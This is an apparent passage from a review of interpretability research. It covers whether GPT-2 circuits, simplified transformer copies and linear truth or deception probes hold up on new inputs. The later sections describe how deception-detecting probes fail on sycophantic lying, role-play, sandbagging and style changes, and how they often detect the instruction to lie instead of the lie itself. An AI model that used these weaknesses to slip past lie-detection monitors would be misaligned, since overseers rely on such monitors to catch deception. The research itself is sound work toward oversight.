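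Nainani and colleagues did not find S2 hacking on the base prompts, where only one name repeats. But even there, the isolated circuit can give the right answer where the full model fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. The circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. With only two possible answers, this means the circuit gave the right name on about 85% of the sentences the model got wrong. Such errors make up less than 1% of the original task, so they hardly affect an average. The circuit's faithfulness in the same test was 0.956.

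Some of this gap is expected, because the model's errors tend to have small margins and almost any disturbance can flip a close decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, and still found a gap. The original circuit had left out much of what leads the model to the wrong name. Restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

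The object in the sentence may matter too. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the circuit's worst cases and found that many involved a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their sentences used only eight objects, so other bad cases may have gone unnoticed.

### Circuits found again on the new sentences

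To find out how the model itself handles the altered prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search for a circuit on each type.

| | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections (edges) | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of heads also in the base circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of edges also in the base circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |

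The search found the same 26 heads each time. The DoubleIO circuit adds ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds ten more for the third. With these edges, the isolated circuits no longer outperform the model, and their logit differences are a little under 80% of the model's.

Nainani and colleagues see this as good news. The model reused every head, most of them in their original roles, when in the worst case a new sentence format could have needed a completely different circuit. They conclude that circuits may be more general than researchers had thought.

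That conclusion holds for the components, but the three-step algorithm still fails. It produces no answer when both names repeat, while the model usually answers correctly. The isolated base circuit also misdescribes the model, because its predictions are far too confident on exactly the sentences where the model's predictions become less certain. In the earlier notation, the stationarity assumption holds if $F$ is the list of heads and fails if $F$ is the algorithm or the faithfulness score.

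The list of heads would help someone decide which parts of GPT-2 small to examine when it processes a new kind of sentence. But someone predicting how often the model will name the wrong person would need the algorithm or a circuit that behaves like the model, and here both would have been misleading.

The overlap figures also make the circuits seem more alike than they are. The base and TripleIO circuits share all their heads, and the base circuit contains 85% of the TripleIO circuit's edges. Yet on TripleIO prompts, the base circuit's logit difference is more than three times the TripleIO circuit's. The few edges that differ carry the information that "Mary" is a repeat. Nainani and colleagues also counted each head once, wherever in the sentence it was active. If they had counted each combination of head and position separately, the component overlap would have been below 100%.

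The new circuits do not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object comes first in the sentence. Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, so Nainani and colleagues suggest that it helps the model choose. They did not work out the rest of the mechanism.

Other changes of wording may alter circuits more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task often fails on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for this task vary mostly with the order of the names for GPT-2 small and with the surface wording for Pythia-160M.

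### Simplified copies of models trained on brackets

S2 hacking depends on how one group defined one circuit, so it could be a special case. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison under more controlled conditions. They trained small transformers, made simplified copies of them, and checked whether each copy still behaved like its original on new kinds of input.

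Researchers often simplify a model to understand it. For example, they might plot its activations in two or three dimensions and infer an algorithm from the plot. In doing so, they assume that the dimensions they dropped don't matter. They can test this assumption by running a copy of the model that uses only the dimensions they kept.

The first models learned a language of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. After `{[()`, for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is `]`. The models had two layers with one attention head each and seemed to solve the task much as a human programmer might. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position, which is 1, 2, 3, 2 in the example. The head in the second layer then finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, here the `[` at depth 2.

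To find it, the second head compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position, the query $q$, with a similar list for each earlier position, the key $k$. The larger their product $q \cdot k$, the more attention the head pays to that position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They found the $r$ directions that best captured the queries and keys in 1,000 training sequences and discarded the rest. If $V_r$ holds those directions, the score becomes $(V_r^\top q) \cdot (V_r^\top k)$.
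- **Clusters.** They sorted the queries and keys from the same sequences into groups and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **All-or-nothing attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This rule does not depend on any data.

They then tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets. The original models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting than any in training.

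On familiar arrangements, a copy with only 4 of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still nearly always right. Clustering led to a similar gap between familiar and new arrangements. A copy with 8 dimensions also did badly on brackets at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Relying on these copies would therefore have led a researcher to expect errors that the original model didn't make.

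Copies with all-or-nothing attention had the opposite problem. They matched the originals on every test except deeper nesting, where they were slightly more accurate. The originals often paid most attention to the right bracket there, but the attention they paid to others led to a wrong answer. The simplification removed that extra attention, so the copies didn't reproduce some of the originals' errors.

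The low-dimensional copies failed because they kept only a coarse record of depth, which is enough for most familiar sequences but not for less familiar ones. One of the main directions in the queries and keys encodes whether the depth is odd or even. When a low-dimensional copy attended to the wrong place on new arrangements, it was usually an even number of positions off.

Friedman and colleagues think part of the problem is that they chose the directions using training data, which contained no brackets nested more than 10 deep. Adding deeper examples might help. But the method keeps the directions that vary most, so it could still drop a weak feature that becomes important on new inputs.

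### The same comparison on computer code

They repeated the experiment with larger models that predicted the next character in Java functions, and tested them on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They made simplified copies by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time, then counted how often each copy matched the original's correct predictions. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages.

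The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The model needs precise attention to copy a particular variable name, but it can often predict a space or a common keyword from nearby characters.

The copies matched the originals as well on Java functions with deeper nesting as on ordinary ones, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next. In another experiment, models translated simple instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The copies and originals showed no clear gap when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and only a small one when the instructions were longer than those in training.

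All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger differences.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

In both studies, the explanation passed its original test because two different rules worked equally well on the familiar inputs. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, "avoid the second mention of the subject" gives the same answer as "avoid any repeated name". On most familiar bracket sequences, a coarse record of depth works as well as a fine one. Only inputs on which the rules give different answers, such as sentences that mention Mary twice, can tell them apart. Biderman and colleagues recommend tests of this sort, in which the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail.

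An explanation can do better or worse than the model on new inputs, so one can't correct for the difference by assuming it will do worse. The low-dimensional copies did worse than their models, but the isolated GPT-2 circuit and the copies with all-or-nothing attention did better. An explanation that does better than the model is more dangerous for anyone who wants to anticipate the model's failures, because it predicts success where the model will fail.

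Evidence from familiar inputs can still predict behaviour on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses were valid. On the training data, a model could succeed either by checking the nesting or by checking that there were as many opening as closing parentheses. All the models learned the task almost perfectly, but they gave different answers on sequences such as `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar sequences usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones.

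But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so their attention patterns were a sign of the rule but not its cause. The effect of disabling a head on familiar sequences also correlated only weakly with the effect on new ones. Li and colleagues could rely on the attention patterns because they had hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new sequences they could check, which a researcher with a single large model does not have.

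## Circuits rediscovered from new samples and new wordings

Nainani and colleagues repeated the search for one GPT-2 circuit on two new types of sentence. Automatic methods can repeat a search hundreds of times, on new samples as well as new wordings. If a circuit is a fact about how a model does a task, searching the same model again with other sentences for that task should return much the same circuit. Here $F$ is the set of edges the search returns, and only the input slice changes.

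### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

Automatic searches treat the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. In one common version, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The search uses pairs of prompts, such as the clean prompt "The book on the table" and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table". It also needs a metric $M$, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

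Activation patching measures an edge's exact effect, here the change in $M$ when the edge takes its corrupted value during a run on the clean prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) state in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this takes two runs of the model per edge and pair. For 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, that is about 65 million runs.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes edge attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating an edge's effect on $M$. It multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which $M$ changes when that activation changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge at once. The estimates are rough, and in one comparison they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects.

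One weakness is that $M$ may happen to be flat at the clean prompt. The gradient is then close to zero, so even an important edge gets a low score, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this by combining gradients from many points on a straight line between the two inputs. The result is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. For $N$ pairs of clean prompts $x_n$ and corrupted prompts $x'_n$, the score of edge $e$ is

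$$\bar S_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(a_e(x'_n)-a_e(x_n)\big)^\top \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial M(x_n^{(k)})}{\partial a_e}\right]$$

where $a_e$ is the activation on the edge and $x_n^{(k)}$ is one of $K$ points between the two inputs. The method ranks the edges by the absolute value of $\bar S_e$ and keeps the highest as the circuit.

Averaging over $K$ only improves the estimate for a single pair. Averaging over $N$ assumes that mostly the same edges in the model matter for every pair. If they don't, averaging removes real differences along with the noise.

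### New samples of the same task

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much each edge's effect in GPT-2 small varies across sentences. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects quickly.

An average can still be accurate despite this. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 independent sentences give a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But the search either keeps or drops each edge, so small errors can change the circuit when many edges score close to the cutoff.

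They then repeated the whole EAP-IG search on new data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. The tasks were the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts, though not for subject-verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple. The circuit error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

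| Source of new data | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 under bootstrap resampling.

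Oddly, resampling an old dataset changed the circuits more than generating a new one. The circuit errors suggest that the schemes did not start from comparable data. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task with two names, the error averaged 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The table is therefore poor evidence that circuits tolerate rewording better than resampling.

The bootstrap average also mixes circuits that match the full model well with circuits that match it poorly. On the same task, the bootstrap circuits for both Llama models disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts. On subject-verb agreement, they disagreed on at least three quarters. Since those circuits hardly explain the models, their instability is weak evidence about how the models work. The GPT-2 small circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% and 8% of prompts in these two tasks, and their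 mean Jaccard indices were 0.67 and 1.00.

The circuit found also depends on the choice of method. Méloux and colleagues varied the sampling and the settings together to produce 330 circuits for the date task in GPT-2 small. The circuits all fell within the same 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, but only 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one model and one task, also found that circuits vary with defensible choices of method. Its circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they are not arbitrary.

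### A score that weights the gradients differently

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when it is rediscovered from a new sample of the same kind of prompts. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's faithfulness differs between sentences, since a circuit can be faithful on average but very poor on particular sentences.

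They reduce resampling variance by changing how the score combines gradients. EAP-IG gives every point on the line between the two inputs the same weight, although an activation may barely move over one stretch and jump over the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves there. This quantity is called conductance. For one number $a$ in an edge's activation, with the line divided into $K$ steps from the corrupted input (0) to the clean one ($K$), the two scores are

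$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Suppose an activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal steps, and the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The activation changes the output by 2/3, which is also its conductance. But EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this activation above another that changes the output by 1. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance avoids this kind of misranking when the effects of different branches are additive.

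One test of CEAP and EAP-IG drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

Most of the variance in faithfulness between samples arises because the score is divided by the full model's effect, so it can become very large when that effect is tiny. If the model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all sentences before dividing, which gives sentences with tiny effects little weight.

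### New wordings of the same task

Circuits still varied with rephrasing even when a better score was used to find them. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written from many templates, and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the single-prompt scores can't explain this pattern, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups too.

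The templates differ in more than style, and a linguist might reasonably call them two tasks. After "The teachers the parent", the verb must agree with "parent", the noun just before it, but after "The senators like to watch television shows and", it must agree with "senators", which is much further back. The second template therefore requires the model to carry information forward from an earlier position, which could account for some of the difference.

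Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits for these two prompts, and the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. On "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.120 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072. The circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong form by 0.224. The reverse swap did less harm. On the senators prompt, the borrowed circuit still favoured the correct form by 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model. This pair was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that a circuit from one prompt can favour the wrong verb form on another, but not how often this happens.

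Circuits for the task with two names similarly depend on wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching or averaging. The 3,000 prompts covered 15 wordings, each with the two names in both orders. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by wording, and those of Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model, did not clearly cluster by either name order or wording.

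The two GPT-2 clusters share many components. The Name Mover head 9.9 appears in both but receives different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find it. When the indirect object comes first, the mark would point to the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

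The separation between the clusters also depends partly on counting two circuits as different when they use different signals on the same edge. The clusters became less distinct when the researchers counted only edges or components. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small kept the same 26 heads when a sentence repeated both names, even though the three-step algorithm failed.

Circuits found from different wordings can differ even in a model trained to have far fewer connections, though such training might be expected to force the model to use one circuit for every wording. Wu and colleagues tried their method on models of computer code in which training had set most weights to zero. For a task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different templates overlapped less in a sparse model (mean Jaccard index 0.31) than in a dense model of similar accuracy (0.37). Making the models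 even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks.

### How an average can describe neither template

Suppose a model has six edges, and prompt templates A and B use different circuits. Half the prompts come from each template, and the search keeps the two edges with the highest average scores over all prompts.

| Edge | Score on template A | Score on template B | Average |
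|---|---|---|---|
| p | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| q | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| r | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| s | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| t | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| u | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The circuit is {p, q} for template A and {r, s} for template B, but the search on all the prompts returns {t, u}, which shares no edge with either. On template A, {t, u} accounts for 11 of the 28 points of total score, while {p, q} accounts for 17.

Keeping all six edges would avoid the omission, but each prompt would then use only part of the circuit. Averaging also drops an edge that scores +9 on one template and −9 on the other, because its mean score is zero, even though the edge matters to both.

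The result also depends on the mix of templates. If 70% of prompts came from template A, edge p would average 6.3 and q 5.6, and the search would return {p, t}. With a half-and-half mix, the search would keep returning {t, u} on new samples, and also on reworded prompts if the rewording preserved the mix of sentence structures. A high overlap between averaged circuits, such as the 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, can therefore occur even if the circuits for individual prompts differ greatly.

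### Competing conclusions

The prompt-specific study recommends tracing circuits prompt by prompt and then grouping them. This avoids averaging over mechanisms that may differ and can reveal groups nobody expected. But a circuit traced on one prompt supports a claim about only that prompt. Extending that claim to a group requires knowing which new prompts belong to the group, and Gemma's circuits followed neither of the obvious divisions.

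Wu and colleagues go further and doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would make every task circuit general by definition, but it would not help predict which circuit an unfamiliar prompt will use. In practice, they propose using the overlap between template circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention on new wordings.

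Circuits with low overlap may still implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which training spreads a function across several components that can substitute for one another, so two searches might select different parts of the same mechanism. The different signals reaching head 9.9 are better evidence of different algorithms than a count of edges, because they reflect what the components pass on.

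Other work, including CEAP and *Beyond Patching* (2026), tries to improve the estimator. *Beyond Patching* uses a spectral analysis of gradients, aiming for more consistent circuits. A better estimator can remove the noise that approximation adds, but exact effects also vary between sentences, and an estimator should not remove that variation, because it is really in the model.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

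Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing search in a procedure that keeps only stable components. Most of their experiments concern image networks. To find the neurons that recognise crocodiles, for example, they start with 50 crocodile images and proceed as follows:

1. Delete each image with probability 0.6 and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with fresh random deletions.
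3. Certify a neuron as part of the circuit if the evidence shows that the search would include it more than 95% of the time, and as outside the circuit if it would exclude it that often.
4. Make no decision about the other neurons, and leave them out of the circuit.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated a search in vision transformers with different random seeds, and the uncertified circuits it found shared a core of edges but otherwise varied. Anani and colleagues ran their full procedure 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object, and the certified circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. Their seeds controlled the random deletions, while the network and images stayed the same, so the result shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that a retrained network would have the same circuit.

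The formal guarantee concerns edits to the set of images used in the search, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. Suppose the search includes a neuron more than 95% of the time, and someone replaces one image. In 60% of runs, the procedure deletes that image anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of runs. The search must still include the neuron more than 55% of the time. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, this argument covers up to

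$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

edits. For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings in the main image experiments, $r$ is 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one image in 50, with 99.9% confidence.

According to the theorem, the certified decision stays the same after such an edit, but the proof shows only that most runs would still reach the same decision. A neuron whose inclusion rate fell from 96% to 60% would still be included in most runs, but a new certification would leave it out.

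The guarantee does not cover new test images, another network or another search method, nor does it establish that the circuit is faithful. Anani and colleagues do report that certified circuits work well on unfamiliar images. On one collection of difficult photographs, certified circuits identified the object 94% of the time, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score on the crocodile images. These circuits, like the GPT-2 circuit that outperformed its model, are a poor guide to the network's errors.

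For GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The larger figures require deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. At that setting, certification favours edges that matter to nearly every individual prompt. With a lower deletion probability and a large dataset, each run would contain a mixture of prompts much like the original. In the six-edge example, nearly every run would then return {t, u}, so the procedure would certify a circuit that neither template uses.

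## Truth and deception probes in new domains and larger models

If a truth probe worked on every kind of statement, developers could use it to catch a model lying. Truth probes often get nearly perfect scores on the data their makers chose, but many do much worse on other kinds of lies or on longer texts.

### How researchers train and score a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and save the activations $x$ from one layer. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

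$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights do not change. The probe is linear because its score, $w^\top x + b$, depends only on how far an activation lies along the direction $w$. A deception probe works the same way, with deceptive and honest answers as the two classes. Models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers usually obtain the deceptive answers with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that tells the model to lie.

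The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a true statement) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5.

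AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks lies above honest text, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

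Researchers normally test a probe on held-out items. This guards against memorising particular sentences, but the held-out items come from the same source as the training items and share its patterns. If every deceptive answer follows an instruction to lie, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. Testing on a new topic may not reveal this kind of shortcut. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and got perfect scores on the other two. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

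In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out items, but the best score on two other datasets combined was 0.722. Most probes did well on the dataset that resembled their training data, where the same answer counted as honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. None scored above 0.706 on role-play, where the deception was in the answer itself.

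### Kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A year later, Bürger and colleagues explained some of these failures by showing that truth occupied two dimensions of the activations, one of which depended on whether the statement was negated. Training on both kinds of statement could separate these dimensions.

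Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of domains in Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta. They used five kinds of truth: definitional (triangles have three sides), empirical (Paris is the capital of France), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. They also built datasets for two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question without any context. The researchers then ask it again, adding a biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, that counts as a lie.
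- **Inverted lying.** The prompt says "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A false statement now does what the user expects, so a true statement counts as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New items from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| One kind of truth | Another kind of truth | Generally high, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical |
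| One kind of truth | Sycophantic or inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | New items from each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

An AUROC of 0.28 means the probe ranks a false statement above a true one 72% of the time. The probe therefore carries more information than one that scores 0.5, and reversing its sign would raise its score to 0.72. But finding out that the sign needs reversing requires labelled examples from the new domain.

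The labels explain at least part of this reversal. In the inverted dataset, true statements are labeled as lies, so a probe that picks up factual truth there learns it with the opposite sign. The instruction to pretend must also change the activations in some other way, because ordinary truth probes score about 0.55 on inverted lying, and they should score far below 0.5 if the labels were the whole explanation.

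Ying and colleagues propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across most domains and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain mixes the two kinds, because any direction that separates its training examples improves its score. Suppose a general feature $g$ and a narrow feature $n$ are both $+1$ for honest answers and $-1$ for lies in domain A. In domain B, $g$ behaves the same way but $n$ has the opposite sign. A probe trained on A may use $g + n$, which is always 0 in B, so it does no better than chance there. If the probe is trained on equal amounts of A and B, $n$ is right only half the time, so the probe learns to rely on $g$.

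This is why joint training can succeed even when probes from single domains fail to transfer. However, the joint probe was tested on new items from domains it had trained on, so the result shows that one direction can work for all of those domains, but not whether it would work for a new one. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, and warn that a new type of deception might still escape detection.

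The similarity between probe directions predicted almost exactly which probes would transfer. The measure was a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to dimensions along which the activations vary more. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But the comparison requires a second probe trained on the new domain, so it can't predict how well a probe will do in a domain without labels.

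Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a transferable direction using training data from only one domain. Their probe for deceptive role-play in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then used labelled target examples to choose a few of the main directions of variation in the role-play data, and restricted the probe to those. This raised the 0.71 to 0.93 and the 0.61 to 0.83, although the probe's weights still came only from role-play. The role-play data therefore contained a transferable direction that ordinary training hadn't found. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of the role-play examples, without any target data, those two scores were 0.88 and 0.66.

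Ying and colleagues also added the truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered factual questions, to test whether the model uses them. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant also affects how well probes transfer. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that the way chat training changes the activations may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they haven't shown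 that one causes the other.

### An apparent effect of model size in Gemma 3

Model size seemed to matter in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which tested four Gemma 3 models from Google. Kumar had each model answer 1,000 factual questions twice, once honestly and once under instructions to answer falsely, and trained a probe on the difference. Kumar then wrote new prompts that added a style to both instructions, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a formal academic.

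| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

The probe became more fragile as model size increased from 4 billion parameters upward. Asking the 27-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate reduced the probe's performance to little better than chance. One might have concluded from these figures alone that larger models do not separate style from deception, and that probes would be useless on still larger ones.

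Kumar argues that the probe had learned superficial differences between the honest and false answers, such as hedging or length. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so they overwrite more of these differences. To test this, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The new probes scored 0.979 and 0.983, and the effect of size disappeared. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the effect.

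The effect does seem to be an artefact, but the added styles don't explain all of the improvement. In the second experiment, probes trained without them already scored 0.916 at 4B and 0.921 at 27B on the four test styles, compared with averages of 0.78 and 0.49 in the first. Kumar also read the 27B model's activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment, which may account for much of the change at that size. The narrow dataset was little help in choosing a layer, because probes at almost every layer past the first third scored above 0.996 on it.

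It is also unclear whether the improved probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The original probe scored these as highly as real lies, so it was detecting the instruction. Kumar thinks the probes trained on several styles probably also detect the instruction, only more reliably. Such probes could still help reveal that a model has been told to deceive, but they wouldn't show which answers are false.

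Kumar also trained probes on each of three kinds of deception and tested them on the other two. The average score fell from 0.66 at 12B to 0.57 at 27B, even when the probes used the best layer for the new kind. The experiment with styles did not address this effect of size.

Other evidence suggests that larger models can be easier to probe. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They retrained the probes for each model and tested them on lies prompted by pressure, role-play, direct instruction and other means. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. So whether probes get worse with size depends on what they were trained on and what kind of change they have to withstand.

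### Two properties that always coincide

Kumar's probe could not distinguish deception from an instruction to deceive, because every training example labelled deceptive came with that instruction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival.

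| Person asking | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit on only the two ally rows, whose labels are 0 and 1. A probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels, so it would be the same probe. Neither more ally examples nor a perfect score on held-out ones can show which property the probe detects.

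The rival rows can. If the probe tracks the secret bit, it ranks the last row above the third and has an AUROC of 1 for truth. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it ranks them the other way round and has an AUROC of 0. Since the two labels are opposites for rivals, any probe's scores for them must satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth score near 0 could mean that the model has learned to hide the truth. The same score would also result if the truth were still in the activations and the probe had been tracking the prescribed answer all along.

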